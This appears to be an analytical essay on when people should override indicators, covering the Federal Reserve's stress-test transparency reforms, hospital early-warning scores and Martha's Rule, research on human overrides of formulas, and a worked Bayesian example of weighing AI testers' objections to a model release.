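Large American banks had long objected that the Federal Reserve set their capital requirements with models they couldn't fully see. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve promised to change its stress tests, and banking groups sued soon afterwards, arguing that the public should have a formal chance to comment on the scenarios (American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*). Michelle Bowman, who later became vice chair for supervision, was disappointed that the Federal Reserve had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

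In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the equations, variables and assumptions of its stress test models, and to invite comments each year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. It adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years.

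Publishing the models is partly a matter of fairness, because a higher requirement can force a bank to hold billions of dollars more capital, and the bank should be able to see the reason and challenge a mistake. Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency* quotes the principle that capital requirements should not escape "meaningful public scrutiny". Outside economists may also find errors that the Federal Reserve's staff have missed. OFHEO had published its model, which is why Frame and colleagues could diagnose its faults so precisely.

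Barr, who cast the only vote against the final rules, thinks banks will exploit what they learn about the model. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he warned of an "ossified exercise" that would give "illusory comfort". Suppose two groups of loans are equally risky, but the model predicts losses of 4% on one and 6% on the other. A bank that knows this can move its lending to the first group and improve its test result without becoming any safer. If every bank does the same, they will all hold more of the assets whose risk the model underestimates, and a mistake in the model becomes a danger to the whole system.

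One reply reported in Hintze's (2026) *Fed’s Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as ‘Step in the Right Direction’* is that examiners can watch for suspicious changes in banks' portfolios. Changing the timing of the test can also help. In the 2026 round, the Federal Reserve published its proposed scenarios in October 2025 but tested balance sheets from the end of December, which gave banks about two months to adjust. Governor Lisa Cook raised this concern, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. The Federal Reserve proposed moving the balance-sheet date to 30 September. If the scenarios come out after that date, banks can't rearrange their assets to suit them. But banks can still adapt to the models, which stay in use from year to year.

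Barr also objects that consultation will make the test slow to change. OFHEO's experience supports him, at least partly. The law required OFHEO to publish its whole model, and Frame and colleagues suggest that this made changes cumbersome and may be one reason OFHEO never updated the model. But the law can require a regulator to publish its model and also to re-estimate it every year.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze banks' stress buffers until 2027, so that it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. It still ran the 2026 test, but the results did not change any bank's buffer. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, calling this the stagnation he had predicted. The freeze could be a one-off effect of changing systems, so a second one would be much stronger evidence for his view.

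Averaging two years' results will slow the response further. If a bank's projected loss of capital rises from three percentage points to five because it has taken more risk, the average in the first year is only four. Averaging also makes the results more stable. If they varied randomly and independently from year to year, it would halve the typical yearly change, because each new result would count for only half. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍, reports a similar estimate from the Federal Reserve, of about 50% less volatility. Averaging therefore makes sense for random changes caused by the choice of scenario, but it also dampens real increases in risk.

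There is little sign so far that the public comments have weakened the scenarios. The Federal Reserve (2026) described the final 2026 scenarios as "substantially similar" to its proposals, and it had estimated that the changes to models and scenarios would not materially alter capital requirements overall. The projected fall in banks' capital ratios shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026, but most of this change came before the Federal Reserve published its models, and stronger banks or milder scenarios could explain it. Any effect of banks adapting to the published models would take years to appear, and might become visible only in a crisis.

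Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the Federal Reserve should stop setting capital with an "increasingly hollow exercise", as 鲍 reports in Chinese. He wants supervisors to use stress tests flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. The Federal Reserve could set capital with a published test that banks can challenge, and also run separate tests with unpublished scenarios to look for dangers that the published test leaves out. In 2024 it ran several exploratory scenarios, including one in which banks quickly had to pay much more interest on a large share of their deposits, but the results did not affect individual banks' capital requirements. A supervisor who found a serious weakness through such a test would still need the power to make the bank fix it.

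## Hospital early-warning scores and staff concern

Hospital patients often get worse over several hours before their heart stops or they need intensive care. Nurses therefore check patients' breathing, pulse and other vital signs at set intervals, and many hospitals turn the readings into a score that determines when staff must call for help. If the score is low but someone at the bedside thinks the patient is in trouble, many hospitals let that person call an emergency team without a reading to justify it. The testers who felt GPT-4o was slightly off did not have a similar power.

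### How NEWS2 turns vital signs into a trigger

Hospitals across the NHS, Britain's public health service, use NEWS2, the 2017 version of the National Early Warning Score. A nurse takes six measurements and gives each one 0 to 3 points, with more points for readings further from normal. A patient on extra oxygen gets another 2 points, so the highest total is 20. The Royal College of Physicians' chart *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) sets out the ranges, which the table below applies to one patient.

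| Observation | Range that scores 0 | Patient's reading | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 21 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation of the blood | 96% or more | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | None | 0 |
| Systolic (upper) blood pressure | 111–219 | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 92 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 36.1–38.0°C | 37.0°C | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **5** |

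None of these readings is alarming alone. The patient's breathing rate is one breath a minute above the normal range, and the pulse is two beats a minute above it. But several small changes at once may be signs of an infection or a hidden bleed, and a total score of 5 requires an urgent response. Two more of the college's charts, *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) and *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), set out what staff must do at each level.

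| Score | Next check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Within 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | Within 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more |
| 3 for any one observation | Within an hour | The patient's doctors review the case and decide whether to escalate care |
| 5 or 6 | Within an hour | A clinician or team skilled in acute illness makes an urgent assessment |
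| 7 or more | Continuous monitoring | A team that includes critical care skills makes an urgent or emergency assessment |

The rule about a single score of 3 is needed because a total can be low even when one reading is very abnormal. A patient with a pulse of 135 and otherwise normal readings has a total of only 3, which would normally lead to no more than a nurse's assessment, although a heart rate that high can be dangerous.

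There is little evidence for this rule. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, considered how clinicians should respond to a single 3-point reading in patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. NICE's *Could this be sepsis* explains that an earlier report on treating sepsis had not supported escalating care systematically because of such a reading. NICE's committee relied on its members' clinical experience and called the reading an important red flag, but told clinicians to judge the likely cause. Even a trigger with an exact number can therefore depend on judgement, both when experts set it and when staff apply it.

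### A low score and a worried nurse

Suppose a man is recovering from bowel surgery. He takes 20 breaths a minute, his oxygen saturation is 96%, his systolic pressure is 112, his pulse is 90 and his temperature is 38.0°C. He is alert and doesn't need oxygen. Every reading is just inside the normal range, so his score is 0, and the nurse doesn't have to check him again for 12 hours.

The day before, he took 14 breaths a minute, his pulse was 70 and his systolic pressure was 135, which also gave a score of 0. The nurse who looked after him on both days can see that he has changed. He is grey and restless, he has stopped talking to the man in the next bed, and he says that something is wrong. He may be bleeding inside or developing an infection, or he may only be in pain after a bad night.

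A better formula could catch part of this, for example by adding points for rapid change, but it would still leave out his colour and behaviour unless somebody recorded them. The nurse also knows what he is normally like, which a doctor arriving with only the chart does not.

### Rules that let concern trigger action

One of the oldest rules for this situation comes from Australia, where Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up a medical emergency team in 1990 so that critical care specialists could reach patients before their hearts stopped. Most criteria for calling such a team are single extreme readings, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90 or a pulse above 140. The last criterion is typically that staff are seriously worried about the patient, even if no other criterion applies. A nurse can call the team on this basis without naming a cause or first persuading the patient's own doctor.

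Similarly, the NEWS2 guidance treats the score as an aid to clinical judgement and tells staff to seek an urgent review of a patient who concerns them, whatever the score.

NICE's current sepsis guidance is more tentative. Clinicians first use the NEWS2 score to assign a level of risk. If they have another cause for concern about a patient who scores between 1 and 4, they should consider raising the level and use their judgement about how far, but they are free to leave it unchanged. NICE (2025) applies the same wording to a patient who scores 0, meaning that all their readings are normal. Under NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis*, ambulance crews should consider a time-critical transfer for someone with a suspected infection if either the patient has consecutive scores of 5 or more or there is cause for significant clinical concern.

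Martha's Rule extends this power to patients and their families. Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in 2021, after injuring her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. Her family had told hospital staff, who did not act on this, that she was getting worse. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. NHS England's *Martha's Rule* describes the resulting scheme, which began at 143 hospital sites in May 2024. NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, must have it in place for inpatients by 31 March 2027.

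Under the rule, staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. A worried patient or relative speaks to the care team first. If they think the team isn't responding, they can phone a dedicated number and ask for a rapid review by a different team. Staff can ask for the same review when colleagues don't act on a concern. NHS England's standards for the scheme require the reviewer to have the right skills and no direct responsibility for the patient's continuing care, and to explain the outcome to whoever raised the concern.

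The caller can demand a review but not a treatment, so a false alarm has only minor consequences, as with a CRITIC message in intelligence. The scheme can therefore accept weak evidence.

### What the MERIT trial found

Ken Hillman and colleagues tested medical emergency teams in the MERIT trial, published in 2005. They randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. Staff in the first group spent four months learning the new system, including the "worried" criterion. For the next six months, the researchers counted the patients who had a cardiac arrest, died unexpectedly or had an unplanned admission to intensive care.

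Staff in the hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But 5.3 patients per 1,000 had one of the bad outcomes, compared with 5.9, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the difference were real, the hospitals would have made about ten extra calls for each bad outcome they prevented, which many doctors would consider worthwhile.

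The trial could have missed a benefit from the teams. Outcomes varied so much between hospitals that 23 were too few to detect a moderate benefit, and the comparison hospitals also improved during the study. Staff in the hospitals with new teams often failed to call them for patients who already met the criteria.

The choice of outcome may also have hidden some of the benefit. About four-fifths of the events that the researchers counted as failures were unplanned admissions to intensive care. But such an admission is a success when a nurse's worry gets the patient there in time, and NHS England counts the same kind of transfer as evidence that Martha's Rule works.

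MERIT is weak evidence about the "worried" criterion in particular, because the hospitals introduced that criterion together with the teams, the limits on vital signs and the training. Nobody can tell how much each contributed.

### Calls under Martha's Rule

NHS England's latest outcome figures cover 16,160 calls made from September 2024 to May 2026. Reviewers decided that 4,986 of these concerned acute deterioration, a rapid worsening of the patient's condition. Of those 4,986 calls, 2,965 led to a change in treatment, including 664 transfers to intensive care, specialists or other higher levels of care. About one in 24 of all calls led to a transfer. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that the total had passed 19,000 calls by the end of July.

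NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives more detail for a slightly shorter period, including who made the calls.

| Caller | Calls to March 2026 | Calls about deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families and carers | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |

Calls from staff were about twice as likely as calls from families to turn out to concern deterioration, which is unsurprising because staff have clinical training and can see the patient's chart. But families made almost two-thirds of the calls that did concern deterioration, so a rule that let only staff call would have missed many of these patients or found them later.

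NHS England reports that 82% of the deterioration calls between June 2025 and May 2026 concerned patients whose early-warning score would not have triggered a review. Of those calls, 14% led to a transfer and 55% to another change in treatment. The score may miss a much smaller share of the patients who are getting worse, because families have little reason to phone when a doctor has already come because of a high score. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate, the score catches 90 of them, and doctors respond well to 88 of those. If relatives then call about the other 12, ten of those calls, or 83%, will concern patients with low scores, although the score missed only 10% of the patients.

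Other calls were about patients whose score on record should already have triggered a review. There were 439 such cases up to March 2026, and in 360 of them the review after the call led to a transfer or another change in treatment. The indicators had worked for these patients, but the response had been too slow, too weak or absent. A right to raise a concern can therefore correct a failure to act on an indicator, as well as catch problems that the indicators miss.

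The count of changes in treatment probably overstates the benefit, because it includes blood tests and scans, some of which the patient's own doctors might have ordered a few hours later. There is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the calls. NHS England advises caution in interpreting the figures, which it publishes to help manage the programme, not to compare ways of detecting deterioration. Still, hundreds of transfers after calls about patients with low scores are good evidence that the callers often noticed something important.

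### Turning worry into a measured indicator

If nurses' worry contains useful information, hospitals could try to measure it. Gooske Douw and colleagues took a step towards this in 2015 with a systematic review of 18 studies, many of them based on interviews. They found 37 signs that made nurses worry about a patient and grouped them into ten indicators. Some were physical, such as changes in breathing, circulation or mental state. Others were harder to define, including a recovery that wasn't going as expected, a patient who reported feeling unwell, and a nurse who was convinced something was wrong but couldn't say what.

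The review explained what worry consists of, but couldn't show that acting on it saves lives. Douw's team then turned most of the indicators into a checklist and tested it on 3,522 surgical patients at a Dutch hospital, in a study published in 2016. Of these patients, 102 later died unexpectedly or needed a higher level of care. The team measured how well each method distinguished them from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Worry alone scored 0.81, and a score based on vital signs 0.86. Combining the vital-sign score with a record of whether the nurse was worried raised the result only to 0.87, but combining it with the checklist raised it to 0.91.

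The checklist may have done better because it made nurses specify what they had noticed. Nurses know the patient's vital signs, so a simple "worried" probably repeats much of what those signs already show. The result may also overstate the nurses' accuracy, because a worried nurse can persuade doctors to move a patient to intensive care, and the move would then count as a correct prediction.

NICE's *Suspected sepsis* (2025) includes concern as an indicator more directly. For children under five who may have sepsis, it lists "appears ill to a healthcare professional" as a high-risk sign, alongside signs such as a weak, high-pitched cry. It lists a parent's or carer's concern that the child is behaving differently from usual as a sign of moderate to high risk. Clinicians therefore have to take the concern into account as they would a physical sign, without first deciding whether to make an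 exception for it.

Under Martha's Rule, the question staff ask each day similarly gives patients who would never phone a helpline a chance to say that they feel worse. Between June 2025 and March 2026, patients' answers prompted 448 of the deterioration calls, and 80% of those calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment.

In the CONCERN trial, published in 2025, Sarah Rossetti and colleagues instead inferred nurses' worry from their record-keeping. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often than the schedule requires, add comments to the readings or hold back a routine drug. The CONCERN system uses machine learning to estimate the patient's risk from the pattern and timing of such entries, and shows staff a green, yellow or red marker. Nurses don't have to fill in another form or decide whether their worry justifies a call.

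The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to use CONCERN or continue with usual care, and studied more than 60,000 patients over a year. In the units with CONCERN, the rate of death in hospital was 35.6% lower and stays were about a tenth shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care, which MERIT counted as harm, were 24.9% more frequent, perhaps because staff recognised sick patients sooner.

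This is much stronger evidence than the Martha's Rule figures, because the comparison units show what happened without the system. But a fall of more than a third in the death rate is a surprisingly large effect for a coloured marker, and other hospitals should repeat the trial before relying on the result. The trial also tested the whole system, and nurses' record-keeping reflects more than their worry. They may check a patient more often because a doctor asked them to, or because the patient is already known to be very ill.

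Measuring worry also has some of the same problems as other indicators. If a worried nurse is too busy to write anything down, the system will not detect the worry. Hospitals that keep records differently may need to adjust the model, and nurses who learn which entries change the colour could add more of them to get a doctor's attention. A hospital that adopts such a system should therefore keep a direct way to call for help.

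### Isolating the effect of the clause

Few studies separate the effect of a concern clause from that of the score or the response team. To do so, researchers would have to compare hospitals with the same score and the same type of team, and let staff call the team because of worry alone at only some of them. That would be hard to justify to a nurse at one of the other hospitals who believed a patient was dying.

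The staged introduction of Martha's Rule offered another way to compare hospitals with and without it. However, the first sites had volunteered, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also affect patients' survival. The sites also implemented the rule at different speeds.

*Martha’s Rule in Action* (NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes, 2026) describes an independent evaluation of how three trusts introduced the rule, along with a public survey and a review of earlier research. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that patients, families and staff felt the rule gave them a stronger voice. This doesn't establish whether fewer patients died. A larger evaluation is under way, and NIHR's *National Martha’s Rule Summative Evaluation* still lists the rule's effect on deterioration among the unanswered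 questions.

### False alarms and reluctance to call

Staff who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. Scores can cause it as easily as worried people can. Some people with chronic lung disease normally have an oxygen saturation of about 90%, which gets 3 points on the ordinary NEWS2 scale and could trigger an urgent review at every check. NEWS2 therefore has a second oxygen scale for these patients, on which a reading between 88% and 92% scores 0. Adjusting the score to the patient removes false alarms without making staff less sensitive to real ones.

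The burden of Martha's Rule has so far been small. In March 2026, the sites that reported figures received an average of between five and six calls each. Of the calls that didn't concern deterioration, 37% were still useful because they raised other clinical problems, such as delays with drugs or tests. A pilot in seven trusts' emergency departments produced only 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026 and needed no extra clinical staff, Healthcare Today reports. The NHS plans to extend the scheme to all emergency departments by March 2028.

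The burden may grow as more people learn about the scheme. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse describes a similar service at one trust that for years received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with real worries about a patient's condition. The nurse reports that publicity has since brought more calls about complaints and waiting times. This is one person's account, but the NHS should adopt the proposed remedy of a separate route for other complaints, so that critical care nurses don't have to handle them and callers don't have to describe a complaint as an emergency.

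Too few calls can be a worse problem than too many. Nurses may fear looking foolish or annoying a senior doctor, and MERIT found that staff often failed to call even when a patient's readings met the criteria. Nurses are likely to hesitate more when they are worried about a patient whose readings don't meet the criteria.

The staff calls under Martha's Rule suggest how common this problem is. Staff are supposed to call when they think colleagues aren't responding to a concern, and by March 2026 they had done so 1,153 times for patients who were deteriorating. Martha's parents see the calls as evidence that hierarchy and "some doctors’ resistance to being challenged" affect care every day. An outside team helps because the nurse doesn't have to persuade the doctor in charge. The nurse must still be willing to bypass that doctor, and hospitals can encourage this by thanking people whose calls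 turn out to be unnecessary.

### Who uses the rule

A right to call is more useful to people who know about it and feel able to challenge a doctor. In a September 2025 survey of 2,047 people, 32% had heard of Martha's Rule. People with higher education were four times more likely to know about it, and awareness was 40% higher in upper income groups. The evaluation of the three trusts also found barriers for older people, people with disabilities or poor literacy, people from ethnic minorities and people who don't speak English well.

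The call figures only partly match these worries. The most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25.8% of deterioration calls but only 21.3% of hospital care, while the least deprived fifth accounted for 14.5% of calls and 18.2% of care. Poorer patients therefore use the rule more than their share of care would suggest. But they may also be sicker or get slower responses from staff, so they could still be calling less often than they need to.

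Other groups do seem to use it less. Children under 16 accounted for 9.2% of hospital care but 6.7% of deterioration calls, and people in the "other" ethnic category accounted for 2.9% of care but 2.0% of calls. About 4% of deterioration calls were about patients whose recorded language was not English, but NHS England has no comparable figure for all inpatients, so it is unclear whether 4% is low.

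A patient who is confused, has no visitors and can't speak English may have nobody to make the call. Under NHS England's standards, a staff member can answer the daily question for patients who can't and who have no family to help, and hospitals should provide communication aids. These patients still depend mainly on the staff already looking after them, so they get the least protection when those staff have missed something.

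## When overriding the indicators improves decisions

A nurse who calls an emergency team for a patient whose risk score is low thinks she knows something the score leaves out. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have compared such judgements with the results of formulas in clinics, courts and companies. Overrides improved decisions in some places and made them worse in others, depending mostly on what people knew and what they stood to gain.

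### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who wrote *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula uses a man's age, job and personality to estimate a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the man has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula.

The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare. Its designers may have had records of several hundred people, none with a broken leg, so they had no data on how the injury affects cinema-going. The doctor doesn't need such data, because everyone knows that a broken leg makes it hard to go out. The break is also easy to check, and its effect is large enough to outweigh everything in the formula. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives supply shortages and planned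 promotions as similar cases in business.

Meehl nevertheless expected people to see broken-leg exceptions too often. Almost every case has something unusual about it, so an expert who wants to disagree with a formula can usually find a reason. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl later reviewed the research and concluded that clinicians who were free to override a formula found too many exceptions and made more wrong corrections than right ones.

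Overriding a yes-or-no prediction either corrects an error or creates one, so it improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert overrides. If the formula is right 80% of the time, an expert who overrides ten cases at random will, on average, correct two predictions and spoil eight. Learning that someone has just broken a leg easily justifies overriding a prediction that they will go to the cinema tonight, but a feeling that a case is special may not be enough.

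### Experts against formulas

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies in which experts and formulas made the same predictions about people's health or behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts clearly beat them in only 6% to 16%. The experts' level of experience made little difference. They did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews, which is surprising because an interview seems a good way to discover unusual facts that a formula misses. Perhaps interviews also produce many vivid details that predict nothing.

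These studies mostly compare experts with formulas, so they don't show what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer and can change it. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), comes closer because it covers 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. The combination did better than people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved on the person's results by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but made the AI's results worse by 0.54 when the AI was better.

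For most catastrophic risks, an AI developer has no way to find out whether its test results or its testers' judgement is the better guide to danger.

### Sales forecasts and bail decisions

Sales forecasts are convenient for studying overrides because the actual sales are soon known. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Software predicted the demand for each product, and staff could then change the figure. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average.

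The improvement was much smaller than it could have been. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), which uses the same data, reports that staff changed 75% of the forecasts but reduced the average error by only 3.6 percentage points. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often made no difference or reduced it. The researchers think this is because managers need good information before they risk a large change, whereas many small changes were tinkering.

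More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction, probably because staff were too optimistic about sales. If the companies had allowed only downward changes, the improvement would have been more than 20 points. Staff at an AI company who are eager to launch may be just as optimistic, which is a reason to require stronger evidence for overriding a bad test result than for overriding a good one.

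The fourth company, a retailer, seemed to do far worse. Its upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover almost any level of demand, so they deliberately set their figures above expected sales. Similarly, testers who ask for a delay may think a fault is unlikely but serious enough to check, so they weren't necessarily wrong if the model turns out to be sound.

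The results for judges are less encouraging. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. A risk score recommends release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, including more than half of the cases where it recommended detention.

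A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one just by releasing fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the score would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. They could do this because the courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient judges had released many defendants like those strict judges detained.

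The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The review *Man and machine* (2026) notes that the study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people. The result is still a good reason to doubt that giving everyone the same freedom to override will work.

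### What good overriders know

The successful judges were about as experienced as the others, and overrode the score about as often and for similar kinds of defendants. They seem to have made better use of facts that the score left out. In a survey about setting bail, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

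The less successful judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct. AI testers could make the same mistake in the weeks after a well-known incident.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases, in which teams of social workers decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For some families, the teams could also see a risk score. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The researchers estimate that the teams also did better than the score would have done alone, but this is less certain because the trial had no group in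 which decisions were based on the score alone.

The teams knew about the current allegation, while the score was based on past records. The score also predicted whether a child would enter foster care, but the teams had to decide whether an investigation would help. AI indicators have a similar limitation, because a capability test measures what a model can do, but a developer has to decide how much harm a release would add.

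Extra information doesn't guarantee a better decision. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists diagnose patients from chest X-rays, with or without the patient's history and an AI's predictions. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though they were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts also gave AI too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information.

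People can learn to use their knowledge more selectively. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports online experiments in which participants tended to mix their own estimates with an algorithm's, which increased their errors by 20% to 61%. Showing them which facts the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%. Encouraging them to depart from the algorithm only because of facts it lacked reduced errors by 34%. Safety testers could follow the same rule by checking whether an existing test already covers what worries them.

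### Feedback and incentives

People need to know how their past overrides turned out to get better at making them. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69% of the companies they surveyed claimed to record the reasons for changing forecasts, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Forecasters at those four companies had no good way to learn which of their reasons were worth acting on.

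Even good records may not show whether overriding an indicator led to a better outcome. A developer that holds back a model never sees what the model would have done if released, just as a judge never sees how a detained defendant would have behaved. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed detailed records from a university whose advisers used computer alerts to find struggling students. It estimated that two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on knowledge the algorithm lacked, such as a student's money troubles. But it also showed that such records alone can't prove that this knowledge made the interventions work.

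Incentives also affect whether overrides improve decisions. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese lender whose loan officers interview applicants and can change an AI's recommendation. Their changes made loans more profitable on average. Officers added more value when they recorded facts such as a family's willingness to help the borrower. They added less when they shared a home town with the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at the busiest hours.

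In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, officers' extra information added more value and poor incentives did less damage. However, fatigue and distrust of the AI did more damage than before. The study covers only approved loans, so it can't show how many good borrowers the officers rejected.

Public pressure seems less useful. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct changed little, and the judges soon went back to following the recommendations about as often as before.

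Fear of blame can also make people follow an indicator. The economist Albright found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame for a mistake if they followed the recommendation. A passing test score could similarly protect a manager from blame for approving a bad release, but a tester who delays a sound one has no such protection.

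### How much an objection should count

Suppose that 2% of a developer's releases hide a serious fault, and that an experienced tester objects to 60% of the faulty releases and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 releases, the tester objects to 12 of the 20 faulty ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Of those 61 releases, 12 are faulty, so an objection raises the estimated chance of a fault from 2% to about 20%.

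Suppose a second, equally good tester examines each release independently. On average, both testers will object to 7.2 of the faulty releases (20 × 0.6 × 0.6) and 2.45 of the sound ones (980 × 0.05 × 0.05). If both object, the chance of a fault is 7.2 ÷ 9.65, or about 75%.

The same calculation can be done with odds:

odds of a fault after an objection = odds before × (0.60 ÷ 0.05)

The odds start at 1 to 49. One objection raises them to 12 to 49, and a second raises them to 144 to 49. For each tester who does not object, the odds are multiplied by 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42. The final odds therefore depend on how many testers were consulted as well as how many objected.

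| Testers consulted | Testers who object | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 19.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 9.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 74.6% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.3% |

In the last row, two objections leave the release looking safer than average because about six of the ten testers should have objected if it were faulty. This assumes that all ten could notice the fault and were willing to report it. If only two of them knew anything about biology and both objected to the model's answers on biology, the lack of objections from the other eight would be very weak evidence that the release is safe.

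Like a precaution against an attack, holding a release is worthwhile when the chance of a fault multiplied by the loss avoided is greater than the loss caused by the delay.

Suppose a fault would cost $100 million and a delay would cost $10 million. Any chance of a fault above 10% then justifies a delay, so one tester's objection is enough if nobody else has examined the model. If a second tester finds nothing wrong, the chance falls to 9.3%, which is slightly too low to justify the delay.

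With one tester, the developer would hold 61 of every 1,000 releases, at a cost of $610 million, and avoid $1.2 billion in losses. In about four in five of those holds, the developer would find no problem, so a manager might easily conclude that the policy is failing even though it saves more than it costs.

A hold avoids the loss only if staff use the time to find the fault. If they would find it only half the time, a hold after one objection avoids an expected loss of about $9.8 million, slightly less than the hold costs. If staff find nothing in a search that would catch 80% of faults, the chance of a fault falls from about 20% to 4.7%, and the developer can reasonably go ahead.

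### When testers influence each other or the rates are guesses

The 75% figure holds only if the two testers judge independently. Suppose the second tester repeats the first one's opinion half the time and otherwise decides independently. Both will then object to 48% of faulty releases and 2.6% of sound ones, so two objections will mean only a 27% chance of a fault. If the second tester always copies the first, the second objection adds no information.

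The obvious precaution is to collect testers' opinions before they discuss them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent human and AI judgements improved accuracy. Discussion can still help afterwards when people have different facts to share, as it may have done for the social workers. But testers' opinions may not be independent even if they never talk, for example if they both read the same alarming transcript. Treating those opinions as separate evidence would repeat the mistake of the radiologists, who counted evidence from one X-ray twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that people who double-count evidence can make worse decisions with AI advice than without it.

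The chance that an objection points to a real fault depends just as much on how often the tester objects to sound releases and how many releases are faulty. If the tester objects to 15% of sound releases instead of 5%, the chance of a fault after one objection is 7.5%. If the tester's rate stays at 5% but only 0.2% of releases are faulty, the chance is 2.3%. If both rates change, it is 0.8%, far below the 10% needed for a hold in the example.

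A developer would struggle to learn these rates from experience. In 50 releases it should expect only one serious fault, and a tester's response to one fault can't show whether the true detection rate is 60% or 20%. False alarms are easier to count, but OpenAI has not published a count for the testers who doubted its GPT-4o update.

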